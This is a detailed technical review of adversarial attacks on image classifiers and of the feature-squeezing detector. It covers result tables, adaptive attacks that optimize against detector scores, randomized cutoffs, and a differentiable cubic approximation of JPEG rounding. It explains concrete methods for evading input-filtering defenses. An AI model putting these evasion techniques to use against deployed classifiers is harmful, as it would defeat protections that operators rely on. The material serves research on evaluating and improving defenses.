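Xu and colleagues tested their filters only against static attacks at this stage. They took the first 100 images that each model labeled correctly from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and attacked them in eleven ways. FGSM, I-FGSM and DeepFool were untargeted. They ran JSMA and the three Carlini-Wagner attacks twice each, once targeting the next class in the list and once targeting the class to which the model gave the lowest probability. JSMA makes large changes to the few pixels that most affect the target label's score.

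The table gives the model's accuracy on the attacked images after each filter. The Carlini-Wagner columns are for the next-class target.

| Dataset and filter | FGSM | I-FGSM | Carlini-Wagner L∞ | Carlini-Wagner L2 | Carlini-Wagner L0 | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no filter | 54% | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.43% |
| MNIST, 1 bit | 92% | 87% | 100% | 83% | 0% | 99.33% |
| MNIST, median 2×2 | 61% | 16% | 70% | 51% | 39% | 99.28% |
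| MNIST, median 3×3 | 59% | 14% | 43% | 51% | 67% | 98.95% |
| CIFAR-10, no filter | 15% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 21% | 29% | 69% | 84% | 7% | 93.11% |
| CIFAR-10, median 2×2 | 38% | 56% | 84% | 87% | 88% | 89.29% |
| ImageNet, no filter | 1% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 69.70% |
| ImageNet, 4 bits | 5% | 4% | 66% | 84% | 38% | 68.00% |
| ImageNet, median 2×2 | 22% | 28% | 75% | 81% | 85% | 65.40% |
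| ImageNet, median 3×3 | 33% | 41% | 73% | 77% | 81% | 62.10% |

With 100 images per attack, chance can shift a figure near 50% by about 10 points in either direction, so small differences between filters may be due to chance.

The MNIST results for 1-bit rounding depend on how each attack's largest change compares with the rounding threshold of 0.5. The Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack's largest change averaged about 0.25, and rounding undid all of its successes. FGSM and I-FGSM changed pixels by 0.3, enough to flip gray ones between 0.2 and 0.8, which may explain the errors that remained after rounding. The L2 attack's largest change averaged 0.66, enough to flip even some fully black or white pixels. The L0 attack turned black pixels white, which rounding did not reverse.

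Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, explain why this success doesn't carry over to color photographs. On MNIST, two groups of pixel values are enough, and they lie far apart. Photographs contain pixels of every shade, so keeping the classifier accurate takes many small groups close together, and a small change can easily move a pixel from one group to another. Choosing the groups to fit the dataset did not solve the problem.

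Median smoothing works best on the isolated extreme pixels of an L0 attack, where rounding fails. It raised accuracy on these images from 0% to 88% on CIFAR-10 and 85% on ImageNet. The gain was smaller on MNIST, where the attack had altered 4.7% of the pixels, compared with 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on ImageNet. The more pixels an attack changes, the more likely several of them fall in the same smoothing window.

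Both filters also reduced accuracy on clean images. Four-bit rounding lowered it by less than two percentage points on the color datasets. The 2 by 2 median filter lowered it by 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 on ImageNet, and the larger window lowered it by 7.6 on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues did not consider color rounding good enough as a defense on its own, even against attackers who did not account for it.

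### Why FGSM and I-FGSM survived on color images

With 4-bit rounding, MobileNet (the ImageNet classifier) correctly labeled 84% of the Carlini-Wagner L2 images, but only 5% of the FGSM images and 4% of the I-FGSM images. Xu and colleagues suspected that the latter two attacks, which are older and simpler, make larger changes than the Carlini-Wagner attacks, and that the squeezing filters are better suited to small changes.

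The paper's measurements support this for FGSM, whose L2 distance on ImageNet was more than four times that of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, but not for I-FGSM. I-FGSM's changes were about as small as those of the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack, yet rounding restored 4% of the I-FGSM images and 66% of the Carlini-Wagner L∞ images.

The model's confidence in its wrong labels is another possible explanation, but it fits the MobileNet results and not the CIFAR-10 ones. MobileNet gave its wrong labels an average probability of 99.7% on the I-FGSM images and 90% on the Carlini-Wagner L∞ images, so the filter had to overcome higher confidence on the I-FGSM images. On CIFAR-10, confidence was higher on the Carlini-Wagner L∞ images (98% against 95%), but 4-bit rounding restored far more of them than of the I-FGSM images.

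The attacks also differ in when they stop. FGSM and I-FGSM use a fixed budget to lower the correct label's probability, even after the label has changed. A Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that meets its goal, so a slight disturbance can restore the correct label. In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested 1,000 images per dataset and found that a 2 by 2 median filter cut the success of targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks from nearly 100% to below 6%. They attributed this partly to the attacks changing images as little as possible.

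In Osadchy's ImageNet test, by contrast, the median filter undid FGSM far more often than it undid the optimization attack. The tests used different networks, filter windows and attack settings, so knowing the name of an attack isn't enough to predict whether a filter will undo it.

### From filter to detector

Xu and colleagues proposed using the filters to detect attacks instead of correcting them. The classifier still labels the original image, so the filters don't make its labels less accurate. The filtered copies serve only to decide whether to trust the label. If filtering changes the output a great deal, the system rejects the image. The procedure has five steps:

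1. Run the model on the original image x and record its output g(x), a list of probabilities, one for each label.
2. Make a squeezed copy with each filter, and run the model on every copy.
3. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its probabilities and those of the original. This is the L1 distance between the two outputs, and it runs from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap).
4. Take the largest of these distances as the image's score.
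5. Reject the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

In symbols, with sᵢ for the i-th filter,

score(x) = maxᵢ ‖g(x) − g(sᵢ(x))‖₁

Because the detector takes the maximum score across filters, a single filter can flag an image, which helps a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect. A clean image's score also comes from whichever filter changes the model's prediction most.

In this example with invented numbers, a model chooses between cat, dog and fox, and the detector uses two filters and a threshold of 1.2. All three images show a cat.

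| Image (invented) | Original output: cat, dog, fox | After color rounding | After median filter | Distances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.88, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.70, 0.22, 0.08 | 0.04 and 0.40 | Accepts "cat" |
| Weak attack | 0.04, 0.93, 0.03 | 0.10, 0.86, 0.04 | 0.81, 0.12, 0.07 | 0.14 and 1.62 | Rejects |
| Strong attack | 0.00, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.30, 0.68, 0.02 | 0.02 and 0.62 | Accepts "dog" |

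For the weak attack, the median distance is |0.04 − 0.81| + |0.93 − 0.12| + |0.03 − 0.07| = 1.62. Rounding missed this attack, but the detector still flags it because it uses the larger of the two distances. The strong attack gets through because the model still labels the image "dog" after both filters. The detector measures how much the model's predictions differ between versions of the image, and they differ little when the model gives every version the same wrong label.

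Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean training images, choosing a value that the L1 distance exceeded for no more than 5% of them. The thresholds were 0.0029 on MNIST, 1.1402 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2128 on ImageNet. The L1 distance is twice the total probability that moves between labels, so the detector rejects an MNIST image if filtering moves more than about 0.15% of the probability, but rejects an ImageNet image only if filtering moves more than about 61%. The ImageNet threshold is this high because filtering changes the model's output so much on some clean photographs that any lower threshold would produce too many false alarms.

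### Detection rates by attack

Xu and colleagues tried several combinations of filters and reported the one that detected these attacks best. On MNIST, the best combination was 1-bit rounding with a 2 by 2 median filter. For the color datasets, they combined 5-bit rounding, the same median filter and non-local means, so every image passes through the classifier four times.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
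|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| I-FGSM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | not tested | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞, next class | 100% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, next class | 100% | 100% | 91.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0, next class | 91.1% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| JSMA, next class | 100% | 83.7% | not tested |
| All attacks, including least-likely targets | 98.15% | 84.53% | 85.94% |
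| False alarms on clean images | 3.98% | 4.93% | 8.33% |

The detection rates count only adversarial images that fooled the model. On ImageNet, the false alarm rate exceeded the 5% target because Xu and colleagues set the threshold on half of the images and measured it on the other half.

The detector did much worse against FGSM than its overall rates suggest, missing four out of five FGSM examples on CIFAR-10. Six of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, and six of the nine on ImageNet, were versions of Carlini-Wagner, the family that the filters undo most easily. If FGSM, I-FGSM, DeepFool, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner each counted once, the average detection rate would fall to about 68% on CIFAR-10 and 71% on ImageNet.

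Combining filters helped most on MNIST, where the best single filter detected 90.3% of the attacks. On CIFAR-10, the median filter alone detected 83.6%, and adding the other two filters raised this by less than one point.

Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high for a system that receives mostly clean images. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, such a detector rejects about 50 clean images for every attack it could catch. Xu and colleagues also tested feature squeezing at the lower false-alarm rates of MagNet, a detector that uses a trained neural network as its filter. On MNIST, at a 0.40% false-alarm rate, feature squeezing caught 79% of successful attacks and MagNet caught 96%. On CIFAR-10, at 1.28%, feature squeezing caught 62% and MagNet caught 50%.

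### The comparison with adversarial training

Xu and colleagues compared 1-bit rounding with adversarial training, the most successful defense at the time, on all 10,000 MNIST test images. The comparison measured how often the model labeled images correctly with each defense, not how well the detector worked.

Under FGSM at ε = 0.3, an ordinary network with rounding labeled 93.03% of the images correctly, without any retraining. A network trained on FGSM examples at the same ε got 92.38% right. Training on PGD examples worked better and beat rounding at ε = 0.2 and 0.3. At ε = 0.4, however, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell to 14.84%, while rounding alone gave 87.60% and the two combined gave 94.21%.

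The collapse at 0.4 is weak evidence about the general merits of adversarial training, because that network had trained only on changes of up to 0.3. One-bit rounding protects fully black and fully white pixels against any change below 0.5. The comparison also used MNIST, the dataset that suits rounding best, and did not include color photographs.

The comparison was also uneven because the attack accounted for adversarial training but not for rounding. Adversarial training changes the network, which the attacker knew, so the attack was designed against that defense. Rounding faced only a static attack, so its high score doesn't show whether an attacker who accounted for the rounding could find other adversarial images that work.

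A 2017 defense contest had a similar limitation, since the attackers knew neither the target model nor its defense. Entries that combined several models with JPEG compression and with a 2 by 2 median filter took third and fourth place. In their conference slides, Xu and colleagues noted that none of the top four entries could withstand an adaptive attacker.

### The same attacks at greater strength

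Even without an adaptive attack, the results depend heavily on the attack's settings. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, kept the same models, filters and thresholds for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but made the attacks stronger. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence setting, κ, which is the margin by which the wrong label's score must exceed every other label's. Xu and colleagues had used κ = 10.

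At that setting, the targeted L2 attack never got past the CIFAR-10 detector. The untargeted version, which Xu and colleagues had not tried on the combined detector, succeeded 32% of the time. At κ = 50, the untargeted attack succeeded 96% of the time and the targeted ones at least 94%. On MNIST, the untargeted attack's success rate rose from 0% at κ = 10 to 87% at κ = 40. As with the strong attack in the invented example, the model scores the wrong label for these images so far above the others that filtering doesn't change its prediction.

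Stronger attacks require larger changes to the images. Untargeted I-FGSM evaded the CIFAR-10 detector every time with changes of 0.07, or 18 gray levels, compared with 2 in the original test. Sharma and Chen judged the distortion on CIFAR-10 to be minimal, but I-FGSM visibly damaged the MNIST digits before it succeeded every time. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against the detector on photographs than on digits.

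Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, retested the detector with their own classifiers and a false-alarm rate of about 5%. They call most of the attacks white-box because the attacker knows the classifier, though not that there is a detector. Across these attacks, feature squeezing had an average detection rate of 94.6% on MNIST, 43.9% on CIFAR-10 and 28.6% on TinyImageNet. For I-FGSM at ε = 8/255, the rate was about 9% on both color datasets. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, it was 0.34%, far below the false-alarm rate on clean images.

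Researchers still use feature squeezing as a baseline. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples, Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes it as one of the best-established detectors that compare filtered copies of an image. *KoALA* (2025) reports that feature squeezing detected few FGSM or Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The version in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses only the 2 by 2 median filter and allows a false-alarm rate of 20%.

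An attacker who knows about the detector can make a low detection score part of the attack's goal, as He, Wei and colleagues (2017) did in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. This works better than raising the attack's strength and hoping that the score falls.

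## Adaptive attacks on feature squeezing and the authors' reply

To get past the feature-squeezing detector, an attacker needs an image that the classifier mislabels and whose filtered copies give almost the same output as the image itself. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei, Chen, Carlini and Song, a group at Berkeley, searched for such images to find out whether combining several weak defenses produces a strong one. They used details and code that Xu and colleagues had shared with them. Earlier in 2017, Carlini and Wagner had bypassed ten other detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, and many of those had failed even against attackers who did not try to evade them.

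Their attacker knows the classifier, its parameters and every filter. They drew 100 random test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, dropped those the classifier already got wrong, and adapted the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack.

### Attacking each filter separately

Color rounding gives the optimizer no gradient to follow, so He and colleagues ran the optimizer on the classifier without it. After every step, they rounded the current image and kept the image if the classifier mislabeled the rounded version. They repeated the search from several randomly perturbed starting points and chose the successful image closest to the original.

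Nothing guarantees that this search will find anything, as He and colleagues acknowledge. It worked on nearly every image they tried.

The median filter was easier to attack because it has a usable gradient. Slightly raising the pixel that supplies a window's median raises the output by the same amount, and small changes to the other pixels have no effect. He et al. wrote their own median filter for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, placed it in front of the classifier, and attacked the two as a single network.

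The table gives the average distances the attacks needed, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column converts each distance into a root-mean-square change per pixel value. Every attack in the table on a defended system succeeded on every image.

| System | Mean L2 distance | Typical change, in gray levels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no defense | 1.38 | 13 |
| MNIST, 1-bit rounding | 3.86 | 35 |
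| MNIST, 3×3 median | 1.29 | 12 |
| MNIST, joint detector | 4.76 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10, no defense | 0.214 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 3-bit rounding | 0.945 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 median | 0.205 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10, joint detector | 0.601 | 2.8 |

Rounding made the attack harder. One-bit rounding nearly tripled the distance between the original and adversarial images on MNIST, and 3-bit rounding more than quadrupled it on CIFAR-10. But without rounding, the CIFAR-10 attack needed a change of only about one gray level, and He and colleagues judged the larger change imperceptible too. Milder rounding on MNIST, to between 3 and 7 bits, left the distance between 1.33 and 1.44, about the same as with no defense.

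Median smoothing gave almost no protection. On MNIST, a 2 by 2 window raised the distance slightly, to 1.57, while a 5 by 5 window cut it to 0.61, less than half the distance without a defense. A window that large can erase much of a thin pen stroke, which probably makes the digit easier to push into another class.

An appendix describes a second attack on rounding. The attack searches the rounded images directly, using a method called Gumbel-Softmax. For each pixel, the attacker keeps a probability for every permitted level and draws an image from these probabilities. A smooth approximation of the draw supplies a gradient, which the attacker uses to shift the probabilities toward a misclassification.

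This attack also succeeded every time, but at larger distances of 7.49 on MNIST at 1 bit and 2.32 on CIFAR-10 at 3 bits. It always produces rounded images, and rounding a clean image already moves it by 2.57 on MNIST and 2.27 on CIFAR-10. So on CIFAR-10 nearly all the distance came from the rounding. An attacker facing only a rounding filter could shrink these distances afterward by moving each pixel back toward its original value, stopping just before its rounded value changes.

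### Attacking the joint detector

He and colleagues attacked a detector from an early version of feature squeezing. It ran the model on the original image, a rounded copy and a smoothed copy, and its score was the largest L1 distance between any two of the three outputs. The attack had to produce a wrong label, keep the three outputs close together, and change the image as little as possible. He and colleagues took gradients only through the original image and the smoothed copy, but they included the rounded copy when computing the score. They kept only images that scored below 0.3076, the threshold that had worked best for Xu and colleagues on MNIST.

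On MNIST, adding a 2 by 2 median filter to 1-bit rounding increased the distance the attack needed by 23%. On CIFAR-10, adding the same filter to 3-bit rounding reduced it by 36%. The detector rated the adversarial CIFAR-10 images as less suspicious than the clean originals, with an average score of 0.168 compared with 0.225.

Adding a second filter and a comparison makes rounding easier to beat. The conference slides for *Adversarial Example Defenses* explain that the attacker no longer has to fool the strongest component completely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier gives an altered photograph of a cat 0.54 for "dog" and 0.46 for "cat", and gives the rounded copy 0.45 and 0.55. Rounding restores the correct label, so the attack would fail against rounding alone. But the outputs differ by only 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the detector accepts the image and the system returns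 the label of the unrounded version, "dog".

### Whether weak defenses add up

He and colleagues tested two more combinations. One was an MNIST ensemble of a general classifier and many specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits. Fooling all the relevant members at once required a perturbation 81% larger than fooling a single classifier. When He (2018), in *Adaptive and Diverse Techniques for Generating Adversarial Examples*, required attacks on both the ensemble and a single classifier to reach high confidence, the difference shrank to 6%.

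The other combination joined three unrelated detectors on CIFAR-10 and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The attackers treated "adversarial" as an extra class that scores above all the others whenever a detector flags the image. They then ran the ordinary attack, but required that this class not have the highest score. The average distance between the original and altered images rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still too small to see.

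One likely reason is that images made to fool one detector often fool others. Images made to fool Metzen and colleagues' detector, one of the three, also fooled the other two 51% and 92% of the time. Images made to fool the weakest detector fooled the other two only 18% and 21% of the time.

Three failures don't prove that every combination of defenses is weak. Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) argue in *ATHENA* that a large and varied collection can be strong. They trained 22 classifiers on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Each classifier was trained on images transformed in a different way, and their predictions were combined by voting. In one of the two white-box tests, the attacker could change each image by up to 5% of its L2 norm, and 7.4% of the adversarial images fooled the ensemble. Raising the limit to 27.5% increased the success rate to 71.8%, but the images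 were heavily distorted and each took 34 seconds to make.

The 7.4% figure depends on a fairly weak attack. It added FGSM steps aimed at one classifier at a time, and a step that fools one classifier may have no effect on the others or even help them. He et al. had optimized against several branches together, which is harder to defend against.

### Xu and colleagues' reply on MNIST

Xu and colleagues reran the attack with He's code against their own MNIST classifier and their final detector. The detector's threshold was 0.0029, about a hundredth of the 0.3076 that He's group had to meet. The untargeted attack succeeded on 68% of the images instead of 100%. The targeted attack succeeded on 44% when the target was the next class and on 24% when it was the least likely class. Xu and colleagues attributed the drop to the different classifier and the lower threshold.

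Under the stricter threshold, an image can no longer pass with one label before rounding and another after it, as in the cat and dog example, unless the two labels are almost exactly tied.

But the reply covers only MNIST. Xu and colleagues did not run the attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet because they had no TensorFlow version of non-local means, one of the filters in their color detectors. The threshold argument also works against them on color images. Their final CIFAR-10 threshold was much looser, at 1.1402, and the adversarial images from He's group averaged 0.168, well below that, though on a detector with somewhat different filters.

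Xu and colleagues also noted that the attack is slow, taking about 20 seconds per MNIST image, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. That would hinder someone attacking millions of images, but not someone who needs only one to work.

### Clipping a finished attack

Their stronger objection was that the attacks changed the images too much. An attacker allowed to change any pixel by any amount can force almost any label, often by making an image that a person would find unrecognizable or obviously suspicious. In the successful attacks on their MNIST detector, the largest change to any pixel averaged between 0.79 and 0.89, most of the way from black to white.

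They therefore took the finished adversarial images, clipped every change to a limit ε, and measured how many still succeeded. At ε = 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the untargeted attack succeeded on 1% of the images and the targeted attacks on none.

Limiting the changes is reasonable, but clipping them afterward is a poor way to test what a limited attacker can do. The optimizer ran without a limit, so nothing kept it from making large changes to a few pixels. When it raised a black pixel to 0.79, one-bit rounding turned that pixel white. Clipping returns the pixel to 0.3, and rounding makes it black again. Clipping therefore removes the changes that got the attack past the filter. An attacker who knew the limit from the start would spread smaller changes over more pixels and concentrate on gray ones near the rounding cutoff. The 0% and 1% success rates are for the clipped attack, and one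 designed for the limit could do better.

Other evidence suggests that rounding does protect MNIST at this limit. Chen and colleagues attacked rounding with 100-step attacks that stayed within ε = 0.3 throughout. They ran the real filter forward but computed gradients through a smooth approximation, an average of the permitted levels that gives nearby levels the most weight. Two-level rounding still made their MNIST classifiers substantially more robust. With rounding levels fitted to the dataset, they could prove for some images that no attack within the limit would work. Rounding helped less on Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing images in the same format as the digits, and made no substantial difference on CIFAR-10, traffic signs or ImageNet.

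Chen and colleagues used rounding to correct labels, while Xu and colleagues used it to detect attacks. With a detection threshold as low as 0.0029, an attack that rounding corrects is nearly always detected too. If the unrounded image gets a wrong label and the rounded copy gets the correct one, the two outputs can differ by less than the threshold only when the rounded copy is almost tied between those labels. The reply's claim that an attacker limited to 0.3 would struggle on MNIST is therefore probably right, even though the clipping test was weak evidence for it.

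Thresholding also creates a different kind of error. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows MNIST images, altered by up to about 0.5 per pixel, that people read as a different digit. After thresholding, the altered and original images are identical, so the classifier confidently gives the original label. On MNIST, limiting how much each pixel can change therefore doesn't guarantee that people still see the same digit.

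### Random cutoffs

Xu and colleagues proposed making the filters unpredictable, since their attacker had to know the exact filter. In their test, they drew the cutoff for one-bit rounding from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625. They then attacked cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at once. None of these attacks limited the size of the changes to the image.

| Attack on the MNIST detector | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely class |
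|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Random cutoff, attack expects 0.5 | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Random cutoff, attack covers 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

The attack on a single cutoff probably failed more often because it kept its changes small. Raising a black pixel just past 0.5 was enough to turn it white, but a slightly higher cutoff turned it black again. An attack covering three cutoffs recovered more than half of the lost successes for the two easier goals. For the least likely class, it succeeded more often than the original attack had against a fixed cutoff.

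This kind of randomness is weak because about 89% of the random cutoffs fall between 0.4 and 0.6. If an image has no pixel values in that range, all of those cutoffs produce the same rounded image, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the defender drew. Widening the empty range to 0.3 to 0.7 covers more than 99% of the cutoffs.

The three-cutoff attack required larger changes to the images. The average L2 distance of successful untargeted images rose from 2.80 to 3.63, and Xu and colleagues found many of the resulting images unrecognizable or suspicious. They also suggested drawing a separate cutoff for each pixel, or choosing random regions for the median filter. Warren He and colleagues used a similar method to evade another randomized defense, which classifies an image by sampling many nearby points. They searched for images that the classifier still mislabeled when moved in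 a few random directions.

### Stronger settings and limits enforced from the start

Sharma and Chen raised the Carlini-Wagner margin κ without using the detection score. They also tried an attack called EAD, which adds the sum of all absolute changes to the quantity it minimizes and so tends to make larger changes to fewer pixels. The table covers untargeted attacks and gives the average largest change on a scale from 0 to 1.

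| Detector and margin | Carlini-Wagner L2: success | Largest change | EAD: success | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, κ = 10 | 0% | 0.57 | 24% | 0.88 |
| MNIST, κ = 20 | 15% | 0.67 | 80% | 0.92 |
| MNIST, κ = 30 | 64% | 0.75 | 95% | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, κ = 10 | 32% | 0.03 | 46% | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, κ = 30 | 78% | 0.07 | 78% | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, κ = 50 | 96% | 0.13 | 94% | 0.21 |

The objection about large changes still holds for MNIST. Every setting that beat the detector changed some pixels by well over half the range on average, and I-FGSM needed 0.9 of the range. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack got past the detector 78% of the time, and the largest change to any pixel averaged about 19 gray levels. Its average L2 distance at that setting was 0.71. The adaptive attack by He's group always succeeded, with an average of 0.60. The comparison is rough because the networks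 and filters differed, but it fits the expectation that an attacker does better by optimizing against the detector than by relying on confidence.

In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) came closer to the test that clipping could not provide. They limited every change to 0.1, or about 25 gray levels, throughout the optimization, added a penalty for the detector's score, and used substitute gradients for the filters that lack useful ones. They tested two versions of the attack on 1,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

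With a threshold that rejected 20% of clean images, feature squeezing caught at most 0.3% of the adversarial ImageNet images and between 7% and 10% of those from CIFAR-10. Rejecting 20% of images at random would have caught 20% of the adversarial ones. Yu and colleagues had measured detection rates of 73.7% on ImageNet and 89.2% on CIFAR-10 against attackers who didn't know about the defense, while rejecting only 10% of clean images.

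However, even an attacker unaware of the detector could usually evade it with the right method. At the same limit of 0.1 on ImageNet, the detector caught only 2% of attacks that maximized the wrong label's margin, against 67% of those that used the ordinary training loss. Yu and colleagues describe 0.1 as a very strong setting that often leaves visible distortion, so these results don't show how well the detector would do against an adaptive attacker who could change each pixel by only a few gray levels. On CIFAR-10, the small average distances that He's group found suggest that such an attacker could still succeed.

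*Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies feature squeezing to models that answer questions about images. Its score measures how much filtering changes the correctness of the answers, which a detector couldn't compute in practice because it wouldn't know the right answers.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) also gives a general reason to doubt strong claims for detectors. It proves that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be used to build a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. Given an altered image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search always succeeds because the clean original is within range. Any image it finds is within ε of the original, where a robust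 detector accepts only correctly labeled images.

The search would take far too long in practice, but the argument gives a way to check published results. Tramèr applied it to 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed.

Researchers routinely test newer detectors against attacks on the detectors' own scores. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) train a second network to check the classifier's answer, and include attacks on that network in its training. Adaptive attacks with changes of up to 8/255 still got past it 51% to 58% of the time on three datasets of small color images. Attacks limited by L2 distance instead, which the training had not covered, succeeded about 95% of the time on two of the three datasets.

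## Making JPEG differentiable: the attack of 2017 and its refinements

He's group had to work around color rounding because it gave them no gradient. JPEG also rounds, but it rounds frequency coefficients, each of which depends on 64 pixels. Later in 2017, Richard Shin and Dawn Song, a member of He's group, took a more direct approach and replaced JPEG's rounding with a close approximation that has a usable gradient. They put this approximate JPEG in front of the classifier and attacked the two as one network.

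### Where the gradient stops

A gradient attack computes how the loss responds to a slight change in each pixel by multiplying the derivatives of all the steps between the pixel and the loss.

Most steps in JPEG are already differentiable. Color conversion, the cosine transform and division by the quantization step only add values or multiply them by fixed numbers, so their derivatives are constant, as are those of the decoder's inverse steps. Chroma subsampling averages four values, so the derivative with respect to each is ¼. The gradient passed back through a chroma channel is therefore the same for all four pixels. Following it shifts their colors together, and averaging preserves that shift.

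Rounding is the exception because its slope is zero almost everywhere. Raising a value from 0.10 to 0.11, for example, leaves the rounded result at 0. The result changes only halfway between whole numbers, where it jumps and has no slope. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the steps, so a single zero makes the whole gradient zero, and FGSM would leave every pixel unchanged. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which presents a method for protecting photographs from misuse by image generators, reports that every pixel's gradient was zero through standard JPEG and nonzero when a substitute replaced rounding.

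JPEG's non-differentiability is an obstacle only if the defender compresses the image after the attacker has altered it. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) considers an attacker who alters the image after compression and can therefore use the classifier's gradient directly.

### The cubic substitute

Let u be a DCT coefficient divided by its quantization step. In place of round(u), Shin and Song used

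r(u) = round(u) + (u − round(u))³

Between two rounding edges, round(u) is a constant and contributes nothing to the slope. That leaves the derivative of the cube:

r′(u) = 3(u − round(u))²

The encoder divides by the quantization step and the decoder multiplies by it again, so the two cancel. The same expression therefore gives the slope of the decoded coefficient with respect to the original one. With a step of 50, the highest-frequency step for brightness at quality 75, the numbers are:

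| Original coefficient | u | Real JPEG returns | Cubic version returns | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.48 |
| 24 | 0.48 | 0 | 5.5 | 0.69 |
| 26 | 0.52 | 50 | 44.5 | 0.69 |

The cubic version is never off by more than an eighth of a step, and the error is largest at the rounding edges.

Suppose the classifier is equally sensitive to two decoded coefficients, whose values before rounding are 5 and 20. The slope at 20 is 16 times the slope at 5, so the coefficient at 20 counts 16 times as much in the gradient. This weighting is useful because that coefficient has to rise by only 5 for real JPEG to return 50, while the one at 5 has to rise by 20. An attacker limited to one gray level per pixel can't move any coefficient by more than 8, so only the coefficient at 20 can be made to return 50. The slope therefore directs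 the attacker's limited changes toward coefficients that are close to a rounding edge.

The slope is an imperfect guide because it doesn't show which side the nearest rounding edge is on. The coefficient at 20 has a slope of 0.48 even when the attacker would gain from lowering it, though it would have to fall by 45 before real JPEG returned anything different. A coefficient at exactly zero has a slope of zero and no influence on the gradient, and many high-frequency coefficients are nearly zero.

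### Why one quality setting was not enough

An attack that uses the imitation JPEG at a single quality exploits that quality's rounding thresholds, which differ from those of other qualities. For example, the lowest-frequency brightness coefficient is rounded to the nearest multiple of 32 at quality 25, of 16 at quality 50 and of 8 at quality 75. If the attacker raises it from 14 to 17, the rounded value changes from 0 to 32 at quality 25 but stays at 16 at the other two qualities.

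| Compression | Returned for 14 | Returned for 17 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 17 | 3 |
| Quality 75 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Quality 50 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Quality 25 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

Without compression, the attacker's change is less than half a gray level. JPEG at quality 25 magnifies it more than tenfold, making the whole block four gray levels brighter, while at the other two qualities the change disappears. An attacker who optimizes only for quality 25 will accumulate changes like this one.

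Shin and Song's remedy was to attack four models at once: the classifier behind the imitation JPEG at qualities 25, 50 and 75, and the classifier alone. Writing Lᵢ for the loss of model i, they followed the combined gradient

Σᵢ (1 − exp(Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ)) ∇Lᵢ

In an untargeted attack, a high loss means that the image already fools that model, so the weighting gives more weight to the models it does not yet fool. For example, if the losses were 4 for the classifier alone and 2, 1 and 0.5 at JPEG qualities 75, 50 and 25, the weights would be 0.18, 0.89, 0.96 and 0.98.

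The same problem arises with filters that involve no rounding. In *Clipping Free Attacks Against Artificial Neural Networks*, Addad, Kodjabachian and Meyer (2018) attacked Inception v3 behind a 3 by 3 mean filter, with changes of up to four gray levels. Their targeted attack succeeded on 95.4% of images with the filter, but on only 3.2% without it. When they optimized for both cases together, it succeeded on 98.4% with the filter and 99.9% without. The first attack had come to depend on the filter. A poor gradient approximation can't be the cause, because a mean filter has an ordinary gradient.

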